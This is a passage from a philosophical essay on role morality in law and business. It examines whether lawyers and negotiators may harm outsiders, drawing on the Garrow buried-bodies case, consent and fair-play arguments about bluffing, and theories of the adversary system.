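Russell's harder case began in 1973, when Robert Garrow attacked a group of friends who were camping in upstate New York and murdered one of them. His lawyers were Frank Armani, who had never handled a murder case, and Francis Belge. Garrow told them in confidence that he had also killed two missing teenagers, and where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers went to look, found the bodies, and told no one. The police kept investigating. The victims' parents, some of whom knew Armani, asked him for information, and he gave them none.

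The lawyers did try to use what they knew, hinting to the prosecution that they could help with two unsolved murders in exchange for a lighter sentence. The prosecution refused, and Garrow admitted all the killings on the witness stand in support of an insanity defence, which failed. The lawyers revealed only then that they had known for months. They received hate mail and death threats. Belge faced a criminal charge for failing to report a dead body and an ethics complaint from the parents of a victim, but neither succeeded, and much of the legal profession admired what the two men had done. Ethics Unwrapped's *canceling lawyers and role morality* similarly holds that lawyers who follow proper professional rules, as these two did, are generally well justified morally because they help settle disputes and maintain justice.

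Luban reached the same verdict by balancing. He thought the value of the adversary system in criminal cases gave the lawyers reason enough to keep silent. But by his own test, they should have asked whether breaking the rule in this case would damage the institution's mission more than it would help other people. Critics have pointed out that an anonymous call to the police would probably have done very little damage, and would have ended the parents' uncertainty. Luban later revised his view to treat role obligations as presumptions that only especially strong reasons can defeat. Sparing parents months of not knowing whether their child is alive might be such a reason.

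The shielding model makes the case easier than it should be. The professional code of the time required lawyers to preserve a client's confidences and secrets. On this model, if the role was legitimate, the parents' grief had no bearing on what the lawyers ought to do.

Russell thinks the lawyers' role excluded the parents' grief as a reason for breaking the confidence, but that it remained a strong reason. He thinks this explains Armani's distress. Raz observed that people who follow an exclusionary reason against a strong ordinary one often have "a peculiar feeling of unease". Russell is inclined to believe the lawyers had to do what they did, but he still calls it a hard case, mainly because the code was confusing and might have allowed an exception for a situation its drafters hadn't foreseen.

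Wu gives a different account of Armani's reasoning. Asked years later why he had kept silent, Armani said, "It's a question of which is the higher moral good." Wu takes this as evidence that he was weighing duties without excluding any from consideration. Wu draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that we must judge case by case which is weightiest. For Ross, the duty to obey the law rests on gratitude, fidelity to promises and the general good. Wu extends this to the confidentiality rule and concludes that the lawyers reasoned within ordinary morality throughout.

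Armani's remarks can be read both ways. In the same interview he called his oath sacred and said, "that's what we went by", which sounds more like refusing to consider certain questions than weighing reasons. In any case, his memory of how he decided can't show whether he decided correctly. If he was weighing reasons, he still had to explain why the anonymous call wouldn't have been better, and he owed the gratitude and fidelity on Wu's list to his profession and his client, not to the parents.

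### A duty to disregard is not a permission to harm

Even if Russell is right that roles filter reasons, it doesn't follow that someone in a role may harm the people whose interests she has to disregard. Similarly, a man who has promised his wife never to open letters from the bank still has to repay what he owes the bank, even if he is right to leave the letters unopened.

Jeremy's friend was presumably worried partly about the tradesman whose van Jeremy was ordered to take. Perhaps the state has a right to requisition vans in an emergency, with fair compensation. If so, the tradesman has no claim to keep his van from the army, and Jeremy doesn't need an exclusionary reason to take it. If the state has no such right, the tradesman can object that an officer may decide which reasons Jeremy considers but can't give him someone else's van. The tradesman cares whether the army has a right to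 the van, and Jeremy's duty to follow orders doesn't settle that.

Russell's account of legitimacy has the same gap. He says a legitimate institution has an important moral claim on the agents under its jurisdiction. That may explain why Keen should respect her mandate and why Jeremy should usually obey, but not why people outside the jurisdiction should put up with the results.

A defender of filtering can reply that there is no gap. If a role validly excludes every reason against an act, then no reason remains that could make the act wrong, so the person in the role may do it. The inference is sound, but calling the exclusion valid assumes the point in dispute. An officer or a bar association can clearly tell their own people not to act on considerations of efficiency or personal taste. Anyone who asserts a role-based permission has to show that they can also exclude a stranger's claim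 not to be harmed. Luban complained that exclusionary reasons would let professionals stop thinking about moral issues. Russell answers that it takes moral judgement to know which reasons are excluded, and that people who enter a role take on a commitment as persons. That is a fair reply to the charge of thoughtlessness. But the lawyer made that commitment herself, and if she can't promise away a stranger's claims, as Applbaum argued, she can't remove them by committing herself to a role.

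Russell's two real cases are also weaker tests of the model than they might be. Keen declined to approve a restart, and the lawyers declined to pass on what they knew, but none of them attacked anyone. Keen took nothing from the patients, who probably had no right to isotopes from a reactor that failed its safety standards. The parents had a stronger complaint, but it was mostly about help that the lawyers withheld. The attempted plea bargain came closest to actively using outsiders. Russell admires it as a way of revealing the crimes without betraying the client. The parents could fairly say that Armani and Belge were offering to trade the location of the children's bodies for a shorter sentence for the murderer. A duty of silence doesn't cover that offer, because the lawyers were proposing to break their silence.

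Some roles allow their holders to ignore certain reasons but don't require them to. Russell calls this an exclusionary permission, and it is much weaker than the permission Brougham wanted. In Russell's example, a fictional tobacco lobbyist acts within his rights but can still be criticized on the basis of everything he chose to ignore.

A filter might also give its holder an excuse rather than a permission. In *Just Doing My Job*, Wells (2024) argues that people can have good reasons to follow the norms of their roles even when this conflicts with what they morally ought to do. Some of those norms concern how to deliberate, and a person who follows them may, for good reason, set aside morally relevant facts. She may then fail to notice that she is doing wrong, and Wells thinks this ignorance can be blameless. That seems plausible for many decent people in bad jobs, but it excuses only those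 who didn't notice. Armani, who saw the parents' suffering clearly, would need another defence. As with any excuse, the victim can still complain that she was wronged.

### What decides which reasons a role excludes

Much then depends on which reasons the filter excludes, and Russell admits that he can say little about what it takes to defend a filter. He says that people usually appeal to structures such as hierarchies, competitions and the relation between an agent and the person she acts for, but he doubts that general pronouncements will help much. Jeremy's refusal to torture doesn't settle which reasons are excluded either. Russell says that the reason against torture lies outside the order's scope, but he grants that a balancer could call that reason too strong to outweigh, and that a shielder could say the soldier's own rules forbid torture.

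The rules of a role can't by themselves determine how far it sets ordinary moral reasons aside, as the rules on lawyers' confidentiality show. The current ABA rules make an exception for preventing reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Russell describes this exception as a requirement to disclose, but in the text Wu quotes, disclosure is only "permitted". Under that wording, a lawyer who learned that her client's kidnapping victim was alive in a cellar could either tell the police or keep quiet, though hardly anyone would say that both choices are morally permissible.

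A filter that always let the most serious reasons through would give the right result for torture and for the cellar, but it couldn't permit a person in a role to do serious harm, because the reasons against serious harm would get through. She would also be balancing reasons again, since she would have to compare a reason with the role's purpose to know whether it was serious enough. The filter would still save her from reconsidering every small objection.

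The Chalk River case suggests a more promising answer, that a role may exclude a reason when someone else can act on it. Keen could ignore the isotopes because Parliament was considering them, knew the facts and could overrule her. Russell comes close to saying this when he grants that we might judge her differently if lawmakers had been unable to react quickly. If so, her mandate alone didn't settle what she could ignore, since it would have been the same even if Parliament had been unable to act. Thomas Pogge makes a similar point about lawyers in a 2006 answer on AskPhilosophers. He accepts that lawyers may fight hard and one-sidedly within limits, but finds the question more difficult when the person hurt is an innocent third party rather than the opposing side, which ideally has its own lawyer.

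W. Bradley Wendel, a scholar of legal ethics, makes a general argument of this kind for the legal profession in *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation*. He argues that the law exists to settle moral disagreements by procedure, and that this settlement stops lawyers from acting on ordinary first-order moral reasons. On this view, whoever made the rules already considered the people a lawyer must disregard. Armani and Belge could say that the profession weighed the interests of grieving families against the value of confidentiality when it wrote its code. But if Russell is right that the profession may not have foreseen such a case, it may never have weighed the interests of these parents. A lawyer today could more plausibly say that the profession has weighed such interests, since lawyers have argued about the buried bodies for decades, though mostly among themselves.

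A person harmed by someone in a role can therefore ask who was responsible for considering her interests. If she can identify that person, and they had the facts and the power to act, the role-holder may have been right to leave the matter to them, and they owe her an answer. If there was no such person, allowing the role-holder to set her interests aside only ensured that nobody considered them.

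The truthful witness to the robbery would have trouble finding out whose job it is to consider the harm done to her. The judge and the prosecutor can each do something to protect her, but neither knows that the accused has confessed. The judge can't disallow a question because the witness is telling the truth, since the trial is meant to establish whether she is. Only the defence lawyer and her client know that the witness under attack is honest, and the lawyer says that the harm isn't hers to consider.

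## Why games and contests permit harm to participants but not to outsiders

Nobody asks whose job it is to consider the harm to a boxer, because both fighters knew when they entered the ring that each would try to hit the other. Lawyers, politicians and executives often compare their work to a contest of this kind. The comparison would help justify the harm they do if the people harmed had also knowingly entered the contest.

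A boxer may punch his opponent because the opponent has agreed to the bout. By agreeing, the opponent gives up his complaint against punches that land above the belt and before the bell, but not against bites. He can't give up anyone else's complaint, so the boxers' agreement wouldn't justify punching a spectator.

### Expecting harm and agreeing to it

Applbaum distinguishes expecting a tactic from consenting to it. Candidates may expect their opponents to slander them, and voters may expect candidates to deceive them, but he denies that either group consents. Defenders of hard tactics often say that everyone knows what to expect, but this doesn't show that anyone has agreed to the tactics. A burglar still wrongs a shopkeeper who expects a burglary every winter and insures against it.

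A buyer who expects a seller to exaggerate will discount what he says, and may end up with a fairly accurate idea of the seller's price. This reduces the harm without removing it, and only for buyers who know how much to discount.

Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, reconstructs an argument from the Kantians Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard that nobody can consent to a lie. On this argument, consent counts only if the person giving it knows what she is agreeing to. But if a man asks a friend's permission to lie to her about whether it is raining, she will stop believing what he says about the rain, and he can no longer deceive her. Strudler answers that consent can be less specific. The friend might agree that one of the things he says in the next five minutes will be a lie, without knowing which. The parlour game Liar, Liar requires players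 to tell each other false things about their own lives, and it would be absurd for a player to complain that someone had lied to him.

People can consent to deception, but negotiators rarely say that they do, so anyone who defends bluffing by appeal to consent has to rely on tacit consent, which a person gives by her conduct. A diner who orders from a menu, for example, tacitly agrees to pay. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021), rejects the idea that business is exempt from ordinary morality. According to Strudler, he holds that people could always make genuine tacit consent explicit without spoiling the transaction. A suspicious restaurateur could ask the diner to sign a promise to pay, and dinner would go ahead. But Sherwood thinks that if two negotiators began by signing permissions to lie, their talk would lose nearly all its content. Strudler isn't convinced, since people could sign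 such a form before a round of Liar, Liar and still play. He agrees, though, that negotiators don't generally consent, because nothing suggests that they want to be lied to or try to convey that they would allow it.

He adds that consent to an activity doesn't cover everything that commonly happens in it. Suppose a woman desperate for a lift gets into Marcello's car, knowing that he sometimes drives drunk and hoping that he is sober today. If he is drunk and crashes, she can still complain. Similarly, a customer who visits a car dealer knowing that dealers lie has agreed to negotiate, but may not have agreed to be lied to.

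### The player who refuses

Consent doesn't fully explain why bluffing is permissible, even in poker. Strudler imagines Puritanical Paolo, who tells a table of poker players that bluffing is wrong and that he doesn't consent to it. They laugh, and he joins the game anyway. Applbaum similarly imagines a man who plays American football wearing a sign on which he refuses consent to tackles. It seems acceptable to bluff Paolo and to tackle the man with the sign, although Paolo at least has plainly withheld his consent.

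Strudler argues that Paolo assumes the risk. He holds that a person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to impose it on her. Paolo knows how poker works, and it would be unfair to make the others change their game for him, so he has no complaint when a bluff costs him money.

In Strudler's account, the permission to harm participants depends mostly on whether the risk is fair. A shopkeeper also knowingly and voluntarily exposes himself to the risk of burglary when he opens his shop, but a burglar can't reply that the shopkeeper assumed that risk, because burglary isn't a fair risk to impose on anyone. The account still needs a way to tell which risks are fair, and the principle of fair play offers one.

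### What people owe to a scheme that benefits them

H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fair play in his 1955 essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?* When people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to similar obedience from those who have benefited. *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi 2018) divides Rawls's later version into five conditions. A person must do her part under an institution's rules if those rules define her part, the institution is reasonably just, she has voluntarily accepted something from it, what she accepted is a real benefit, and cooperating requires some sacrifice from the members. In Tosi's example, a town runs trains with ticket machines but no barriers, and a passenger who boards without a ticket takes advantage of everyone who bought one.

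For outsiders, the important condition is acceptance. Hart's version refers only to people who have benefited, and John Simmons's essay *The Principle of Fair Play* asks whether it obliges participants alone or everyone who benefits from the enterprise. Robert Nozick thought the second possibility absurd. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neighbours who find a public address system and draw up a rota under which each adult spends one day a year playing records and telling stories over it. One resident never agreed to this, but he sometimes opens his window and enjoys what he hears. Nozick denied that this resident must give up a day when his turn comes. He argued that people can't hand out benefits nobody asked for and then demand payment, just as they can't throw books into strangers' houses and send a bill.

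Rawls's requirement of voluntary acceptance partly meets this objection, since the train passenger chose to board and Nozick's resident could hardly avoid hearing the loudspeakers. But Tosi treats acceptance as a state of mind. Someone accepts a benefit if she welcomes it, knows the scheme's rules and gets enough from it to justify the burden of following them. On that view the resident might owe his day after all, provided the entertainment is worth a day to him. Tosi even thinks merely receiving a benefit is sometimes enough to create an obligation. But he agrees with Ronald Dworkin that a passer-by who stops to enjoy a street musician owes the musician nothing. Fair play concerns cooperative schemes with rules, and doesn't require people to give something in return for every pleasant thing others do near them.

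### Turning a duty into a permission

Applbaum uses the principle to show that someone has a permission, whereas philosophers normally use it to show that someone has a duty, such as to buy a ticket or obey the law. He is surprised that this is the most promising defence of some deceptive, coercive and even violent practices.

If Paolo owes it to the other players to tolerate their bluffs, because he has joined a game that they keep going by tolerating each other's, then he has no complaint against a player who bluffs him, whether or not he consented. The resulting permission to bluff covers only people who owe that duty, so the same player may not deceive the barman about who is paying for the drinks. Simmons suggests that the principle has force even among criminals, which makes its narrow reach easier to see. A bank robber who runs off with all the money may treat his partners unfairly,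 but the partners' rules give none of them moral permission to rob the bank.

Applbaum develops necessary and sufficient conditions for a permission of this kind and asks whether games in business, law and politics meet them. Adapting Tosi's five conditions to the person who suffers the harm gives a list that a judge can apply:

1. The rules allow the act, and she could have known that they do.
2. The scheme is reasonably just, and its benefits and burdens fall fairly on the people it affects.
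3. She willingly took its benefits when she could have gone without them.
4. Those benefits are worth what the rules expose her to.
5. The people who harm her put up with the same treatment themselves.

Defenders of sharp practice often address only the first condition. Applbaum grants that the rules of politics may allow slander, but he denies that this makes slander fair to the candidate or the voters. Some acts may remain wrong even if all five conditions hold, just as a contract to commit murder gives nobody permission to do so.

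The third condition is stricter than Tosi's because it requires more than a welcoming attitude. That seems right for a condition that permits harm. If a ticket inspector wrongly assumes that a passenger is glad of the trains, the mistake costs the passenger a fare. Someone who deceives a stranger because he assumes she privately welcomes the scheme usually can't check whether she does, and he has a strong incentive to assume it.

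### A rival, a customer and a neighbour

The best-known attempt to treat business as a game is Albert Carr's essay *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. A page of extracts, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, includes his claim that most business bluffing is like bluffing in poker, "which does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer". The business blog Vested Way quotes a passage in which Carr says that executives bluff customers, dealers, labour unions, government officials and other departments of the same company. In poker, only players can lose money to a bluff, but it is less clear that everyone on Carr's list is a player in the business game.

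His argument works best for a rival negotiator. Thomas Carson's 1993 paper *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* describes someone selling a house who says that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will take, when he would accept $80,000. Carson counts this as a lie by standard definitions. Suppose both seller and buyer are experienced dealers, and the buyer also lies about the most she can pay. Strudler explains how both gain from a practice that allows this. If only one side revealed its limit, the other would press for that price. When both may misstate their limits, both have some protection, and haggling still gives each a rough idea of the other's limit. Both dealers know the practice and either can walk away, so the five conditions hold fairly well. They don't hold for a lie about the state of the roof, because the buyer could then get something quite different from what she paid for.

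Strudler's own example of a harmless lie is less convincing. In Madrid he asked a taxi driver to move about ten boxes to his new apartment and offered to pay extra. The driver said there were far too many. Strudler believed him and rented a car instead, while the driver left cursing him for refusing to bargain. Only later did Strudler realise that the driver had been haggling. Strudler sees nothing wrong in the lie, but on his own account people assume only the risks they know about, and he didn't know about this one. The driver probably had a good excuse if most of his customers understood the convention.

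A woman haggling over a used car can lie about what she can afford, so it may be fair for the dealer to lie about his lowest price. But he haggles every day, and she does it perhaps once in six years. Strudler accepts that a naive buyer may not assume the risk of being deceived, and that a seller who can't tell whether a buyer is naive is in danger of wronging her. Carr also counts the "concealment of pertinent facts" as bluffing, which covers much more than prices. Someone who buys a child's car seat at a marked price isn't haggling and has nothing to bluff with. She gains nothing from the manufacturer's freedom to hide a failed crash test. Buying the seat doesn't mean she chose to play a game that allows such concealment.

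A factory's neighbours are in a worse position than its rivals. Suppose the manager knows from tests that fumes from a new plant are dangerous. To avoid a delay that would lose him a contract, he tells people living nearby that the fumes are harmless. Competition may permit him to mislead a rival firm, but the neighbours aren't bidding for the contract. They can't protect themselves by bluffing back, and they can leave only by selling their homes. A neighbour who bought her house cheaply because of an existing smell may have accepted the smell in return for the low price, and might have no complaint about it, but she didn't agree to be lied to about whether the fumes were poisoning her.

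### Whether anyone is really outside

The manager's best reply is that the neighbour is a participant after all. Courts protect her title to the house, markets supply her food, and her brother may work at the factory. The witness to the robbery also benefits from courts that try robbers, and if the police accused her of something, she would want a lawyer who fought hard. On this view, people who benefit from these institutions can't call themselves outsiders when some of the harm reaches them.

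The reply is right that both women owe something. The witness, for example, probably owes the court her testimony. But neither woman seems to have accepted the benefits as a poker player does, because few people could live without buying anything and nobody can opt out of the protection of the criminal law. David Hume answered a similar argument about consent to government in 1748. He compared it to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep that he consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

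The two women may be glad of courts and markets, which would count as acceptance on Tosi's view. Even then, he says, the return that fair play requires is following the scheme's rules. The witness has done this by coming to court and telling the truth, and the neighbour does it by paying for what she buys. The manager needs a rule that also requires the neighbour to put up with his lie, and the market has no such rule. The lawyer has a better case, because the court's rules do expose witnesses to cross-examination. But Tosi's conditions also require those rules to be reasonably fair, and the witness's benefits from the courts can't show that it is fair to let a lawyer discredit someone the lawyer knows to be truthful.

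The factory looks more like a free rider than its neighbours do, since it relies on them not to dump their waste on its land. The manager might say that if neighbours won't bear the fumes, the factory will have to install filters and all its customers will pay more. In a handout on fair play, Arneson (2011) considers the objection that a free rider harms nobody if her use of a good leaves just as much for others, and one of his replies is that when some beneficiaries don't pay their share, others must pay more. But the neighbour already pays the same price for the factory's products as everyone else, so breathing the fumes would be an extra burden.

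A defender can drop the claim about acceptance and argue that anyone would have reason to choose such a system before knowing whether she would be a defendant or a witness. That may be a good argument, but it depends on how well the system serves the people under it. It doesn't need the claim that everyone is a participant, because it would apply equally to someone who had never taken any benefit from the courts.

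### Contests that nobody can leave

If everyone counts as a participant in courts and markets because nobody can leave them, that also makes them less like poker, which players can quit. Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, argues that there are limits on how far such institutions may set even their own members against each other. He calls an institution "substantially engulfing" if it controls access to important goods and its members aren't expected to be free to leave or dissolve it at will. This describes the basic economic rules of a society, but not a casual game of tennis, which has neither feature.

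Hussain's main example is a physics department with two junior professors. At first, each will get tenure if she makes a significant contribution to her field, whatever happens to the other. Then the department changes the rules so that only the one who contributes more will get it. Each has a 50 per cent chance under either scheme, and the judging is equally fair. But under the new rules, every paper one of them publishes pushes the other closer to losing her job, and each has a strong reason to disregard what she is doing to her colleague. Hussain thinks this mistreats them both, even if they are good friends and stay friends.

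Hussain stipulates that the department could afford to give tenure to both, so the rivalry looks unnecessary. The new scheme would be easier to defend if there were money for only one post, but he would still deny that scarcity makes a contest unavoidable. If two patients need the only available kidney, a hospital can hold a lottery or have them play tennis for it. One patient goes without in both cases, but only the tennis match makes each try to get the kidney by defeating the other.

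Hussain's explanation is that members of some associations ought to care about each other's successes and failures, so an engulfing institution must not give them serious reasons to stop caring about the things that matter to that relationship. He applies this to a country with fewer jobs than job seekers, where people need a wage to buy health insurance, so anyone who gets a job threatens someone else's medical care. Readers who think citizens owe each other only respect for their rights may reject this, and Hussain says a complete defence of his view is beyond the scope of his article. His most extreme example requires much less agreement about what people owe each other. An emperor throws two men into an arena and announces that only one may leave. Hussain thinks basic humanity is enough to condemn this, however fairly the emperor enforces his rule.

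These criticisms apply to institutions and don't show that a junior professor wrongs her colleague by publishing a good paper. But suppose she lies to him about a grant deadline. A poker player can tell Paolo that he was free not to play, but she can't say the same to a colleague whose career depends on the department.

Pogge accepts that contests can serve purposes that their players don't pursue. A football match is more exciting if the players try to win than if they try to make it exciting, and courts may likewise reach fairer results if lawyers try to win. But footballers may not bribe the referee or poison the other team. Where innocent third parties would be hurt, Pogge suggests that a lawyer may not do for a client what it would be wrong for the client to do for himself. If it would be wrong for a rapist to seek a lighter sentence by making groundless suggestions about his victim's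 sexual morals, it would be wrong for his lawyer to make them for him.

This limit would solve the problem of hired hands, because acting for somebody else would no longer add any permission. In the robbery case, the lawyer could try to make the witness look like a liar only if the robber could rightly do so when conducting his own defence. The robber knows that she saw him do it, and it is hard to think of anything he could say to her that would make the attempt permissible.

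## Whether the good of the legal system justifies what lawyers do to others

Lawyers often defend their work by saying that the adversary system, in which each lawyer argues for one side and a judge or jury decides between them, does enough good to justify the harm lawyers cause along the way. Even someone who never accepted the rules of the courts may live in a freer and safer country because of them. If this defense is right, it may not matter much whether the truthful witness is a participant or an outsider.

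The argument seems better in some kinds of case than in others, as two trials with the same cross-examination can illustrate. In the first, a man accused of murder faces life in prison. He has told his lawyer that he did it, and a neighbour testifies, accurately, that she saw him leave the victim's flat. In the second, a company is refusing to pay a supplier $2 million, claiming the goods came late. Its director has told its lawyer that they came on time, and a warehouse clerk testifies, accurately, that she signed for them. Both witnesses were subpoenaed. In each trial, the lawyer brings up the witness's old drinking problem to persuade the jury that she made up her story.

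### How partisanship could lead to justice

Lawyers who try to mislead a jury do not obviously help it reach a just verdict. Defenders of the legal system usually offer what Applbaum calls an equilibrium argument, which holds that people who each pursue narrow aims together produce a good result. He finds three images behind such arguments. The first is a division of labour, in which each specialist looks after one set of interests. The second is a balance between two opponents, which tips the wrong way if either slackens. The third is Adam Smith's invisible hand, under which no individual's choices affect the outcome.

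The balance seems the best fit for a courtroom, but the claims people make for it vary in strength. The strongest is that partisans do better than people who all try to consider everything. A weaker claim, which Applbaum says people often make about lawyers and soldiers, is that if some people fight as partisans then everyone should, though it might be better still if nobody did. The weakest is that the institution anticipates the bad effects of partisanship and neutralises them. This claim gives our two lawyers little help, because the judge and the opposing lawyer can't easily neutralise an attack on an honest witness when they don't know that she is honest.

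In *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics*, Wendel lists Monroe Freedman's reasons for exempting lawyers' lawful tactics from moral criticism. Freedman thought creative advocacy can improve the law, and lawyers who are independent of the state help keep a society free. He also thought adversarial litigation was an effective way to find the truth, and that a vulnerable client shouldn't have to worry that his lawyer might inform on him.

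The appeal to truth is awkward here, since both lawyers are trying to stop the jury from finding it. The appeal to confidentiality is much stronger. In a 1966 article, Freedman imagined a man wrongly accused of a street robbery. The man admits to his lawyer that he was a block away five minutes before it happened. One witness mistakenly identifies him as the robber. An elderly woman then testifies, truthfully, that she saw him a block away, which makes a conviction almost certain. His lawyer could save him by making her seem confused and short-sighted. If lawyers refused to discredit a witness whenever a client's confidences showed that the witness was right, this client would have done better to lie to his lawyer.

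Because this client is innocent, a friend with no legal role might also be permitted to discredit the woman for him. The example doesn't directly justify doing the same for a murderer. But it gives a reason for a general policy, since a lawyer who wants innocent clients to speak freely may have to promise every client the same treatment.

### What a lawyer owes a client who is in the wrong

Charles Fried's defence of the lawyer in his 1976 article *The Lawyer as Friend* depends less on how well courts work. In a tribute to Fried, Kennedy (2025) quotes his view that a lawyer is a "special purpose friend" and that "justice is not all", because we may reserve part of our concern for whomever we choose. Nobody has to spend each evening with whichever stranger needs company most, and Fried thought a lawyer may likewise devote herself to a client who deserves her help less than others do.

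This answers someone who complains that the lawyer should have worked for a better cause, but not the clerk, who never wanted the lawyer's concern and asks only that the lawyer not ruin her name. The lawyer's right to favour a client, like the mother's right to pay for her son's piano lessons, doesn't include a right to injure others for that person's sake. Fried partly accepted this. He distinguished unjust results that are the law's fault from wrongs a lawyer commits personally, such as lying to people or humiliating them, and he didn't think friendship permitted the personal wrongs.

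Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, defends lawyers by appeal to individual autonomy, equality and diversity. The law lets people make contracts, form companies and leave property to whomever they like, but most people need a lawyer to use it. If lawyers helped only with projects they approved of, people whose values lawyers disliked would have less access to the law than others. Pepper therefore thinks it is good, not merely tolerable, for lawyers to refrain from judging what their clients do within the law. His defense doesn't rely on the adversarial nature of trials, since most legal work happens outside court.

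Luban replied in the same year that people often keep each other from doing lawful but nasty things by refusing to help, and that he didn't see why lawyers should be an exception. A lawful choice can still be a bad one, and respecting someone's autonomy to make a choice doesn't always mean helping him carry it out.

Pepper himself worries about lawyers who learn to treat law as something they can manipulate. If the law is the only limit on an amoral lawyer, and a clever one can bend it, little limits her. The most promising remedy he considers is a moral dialogue in which lawyer and client discuss whether the client should do what the law allows. This could help in the commercial suit, where the director might be ashamed of what his lawyer proposes to do to the clerk. But if he isn't ashamed, his autonomy is a poor reason to go ahead, because it covers how he runs his own life and business,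 not what happens to the clerk's reputation.

### From the act to the institution in four steps

In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), Luban set out what a lawyer has to show if she wants the good of the system to justify a particular act. (He calls the argument the "adversary system excuse", but lawyers who make it usually claim a justification.) It has four steps:

1. She justifies the act by showing that a role obligation requires it.
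2. She justifies the obligation by showing that her role needs it.
3. She justifies the role by showing that the institution needs it.
4. She justifies the institution by showing that it is morally good.

Luban's main point is that this chain of justification is only as strong as its weakest step. Lawyers tend to talk about the last step, the good that courts do, and assume that it justifies their own particular actions.

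Even when a lawyer accepts an obligation, it can be hard to tell what it requires her to do. Kruse (2011), in *Professional Role and Professional Judgment*, notes that the ABA's Model Rules include a duty to pursue a client's "legitimate interests" but don't specify which interests are legitimate. In an example from her own clinical teaching, a law student represents a fifteen-year-old boy charged with felony burglary for cutting the tags off a hat in a shop. The court will dismiss the charge if he stays out of trouble for six months and takes a drug awareness class, but the class costs $30, which his family hasn't been able to pay. The rules forbid lawyers to give clients financial assistance but let them pay a poor client's court costs, and the fee could count as either. To decide what her role requires here, a lawyer needs a theory of that role. If she thinks her job is to free the boy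 from the court's supervision, she will probably want to pay. If she thinks it is to help rehabilitate him, she might worry that paying would hide his resistance to the class.

Kruse thinks rigorous theory can restrain lawyers' tendency to interpret their duties in self-serving ways. That danger seems greater in the commercial suit, because a lawyer with a rich client has a strong incentive to believe he has a duty to win.

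The step from role to obligation looks weaker still. Under the ABA's standards for criminal defence from 1971 to 1980, lawyers were not supposed to discredit witnesses they knew to be truthful, and being a defence lawyer was still recognisably the same job. As for the institution, Luban was unconvinced by the usual arguments that adversary trials are better than the alternatives. He compared adversary trials with those in West Germany, where judges did much of the questioning. He defended the adversary system on the pragmatic grounds that it seems to work about as well as other systems, some system is necessary, and replacing this one would be expensive. Those are good enough reasons to keep the system, but they don't justify a serious wrong to the clerk.

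Luban found the argument much stronger for criminal defence, where he thought the lawyer's purpose was to protect an individual from the state. Governments have police forces and prisons, and they have often misused them. Many legal systems therefore protect the accused more than a simple search for accuracy would, for example by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt even though this lets some guilty people go free. A lawyer who gets a guilty man acquitted may be doing what this part of the system is meant to do. In a suit between two companies, anything one side gains unfairly comes from the other, and there is no comparable reason to favour the company that owes the money.

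But the neighbour doesn't have the state's power, and overprotecting the accused at her expense doesn't obviously restrain the state. Luban recognised this in at least one kind of case. He thought that a defence lawyer should not attack a truthful rape complainant by making it look as if she had consented, because she too needed protection from something more powerful than herself, the prejudices that such an attack exploits. The same concern seems to extend, to some degree, to other witnesses whose past a jury will hold against them.

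### Respect for law and the pursuit of justice

Wendel objects to judging lawyers one act at a time. If someone criticises a lawyer for helping American Nazis get a permit to march through Skokie, she can reply that she loathes them but belongs to an institution that provides unpopular people with representation. Like Rawls, Wendel distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an act within it, and he thinks that people who argue about lawyers should not switch between the two. He points out that Freedman does this. Freedman said that lawyers should publicly justify their choice of clients, and challenged Michael Tigar over his defence of John Demjanjuk, accused of being the concentration camp guard "Ivan the Terrible". Yet Freedman thought that once a lawyer had taken a client, nobody could morally criticise her lawful tactics.

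From a witness's point of view, Freedman had this backwards. Taking on a murderer as a client does nothing to the neighbour, but the cross-examination may harm her for years.

Wendel's own theory makes fidelity to law the lawyer's central duty, because lawyers who acted on their own moral views would reopen disagreements that the law had settled. But a lawyer must protect what her client is legally entitled to, not whatever he wants. The company has an interest in keeping the $2 million but, on the facts its director has admitted, is not entitled to it. The murderer, however, is entitled to make the prosecution prove its case.

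It is less clear whether that entitlement includes the attack on the neighbour. The law may allow the attack, but that doesn't settle whether a lawyer should make it. A lawyer who declines to call the neighbour a liar doesn't break the law or reopen a question it has settled. Wendel can answer that the accused is entitled to a lawyer who uses every lawful means, but this needs a separate argument. He also grants that political justification can leave a "moral remainder", so a lawyer who acts rightly in her role may still have something to atone for. The neighbour could therefore have grounds for complaint even if Wendel approved of the cross-examination.

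In *The Practice of Justice* (1998), William Simon proposed that lawyers do whatever seems likely to promote justice in the particular case, rather than leave justice to the system. By justice he mostly meant the legal merits, not the lawyer's private morality. He thought a lawyer could leave more to the official procedure when it was reliable. In both our trials the procedure is unreliable on the point at issue, because the lawyer knows that the witness is honest and the court does not. Simon applied the same standard to criminal defence, although he allowed aggressive tactics where they would prevent a gravely unjust punishment.

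Simon and Wendel disagreed about a prosecutor named Bibb, who had investigated a case for two years and concluded that the defendants were innocent. His office still assigned him to present the case against them, but he acted on his own view. Wendel thought this disrespected the legal system, because the decision belonged to Bibb's superiors, who had presumably considered all the evidence. Simon (2015) agrees that institutional structure matters and that lawyers may not routinely act on their own opinion of a case. But Wendel's objection doesn't apply to our two lawyers, because they have no superior who knows what they know and has decided that the witness deserves this treatment.

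Critics of views like Simon's fear that clients would have no real advocates. Pepper quotes the law professor Albert Alschuler, who said that if lawyers were equally loyal to everyone, clients would have only judges, "a whole series of them". This is a fair warning about lawyers who would abandon any client they doubt, but it has less force against a lawyer who argues hard for the accused while refusing to use one tactic.

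Some later defenders of the lawyer's traditional role call for less zeal than Brougham did. Tim Dare, in *The Counsel of Rogues?* (2009), defends lawyers as neutral partisans, but he argues that their role includes only zeal for a client's legal rights, not the "hyper-zeal" that seeks every advantage the law can be made to yield. In the commercial suit, this leads to much the same result as Wendel's theory, since the company has no right to the supplier's money.

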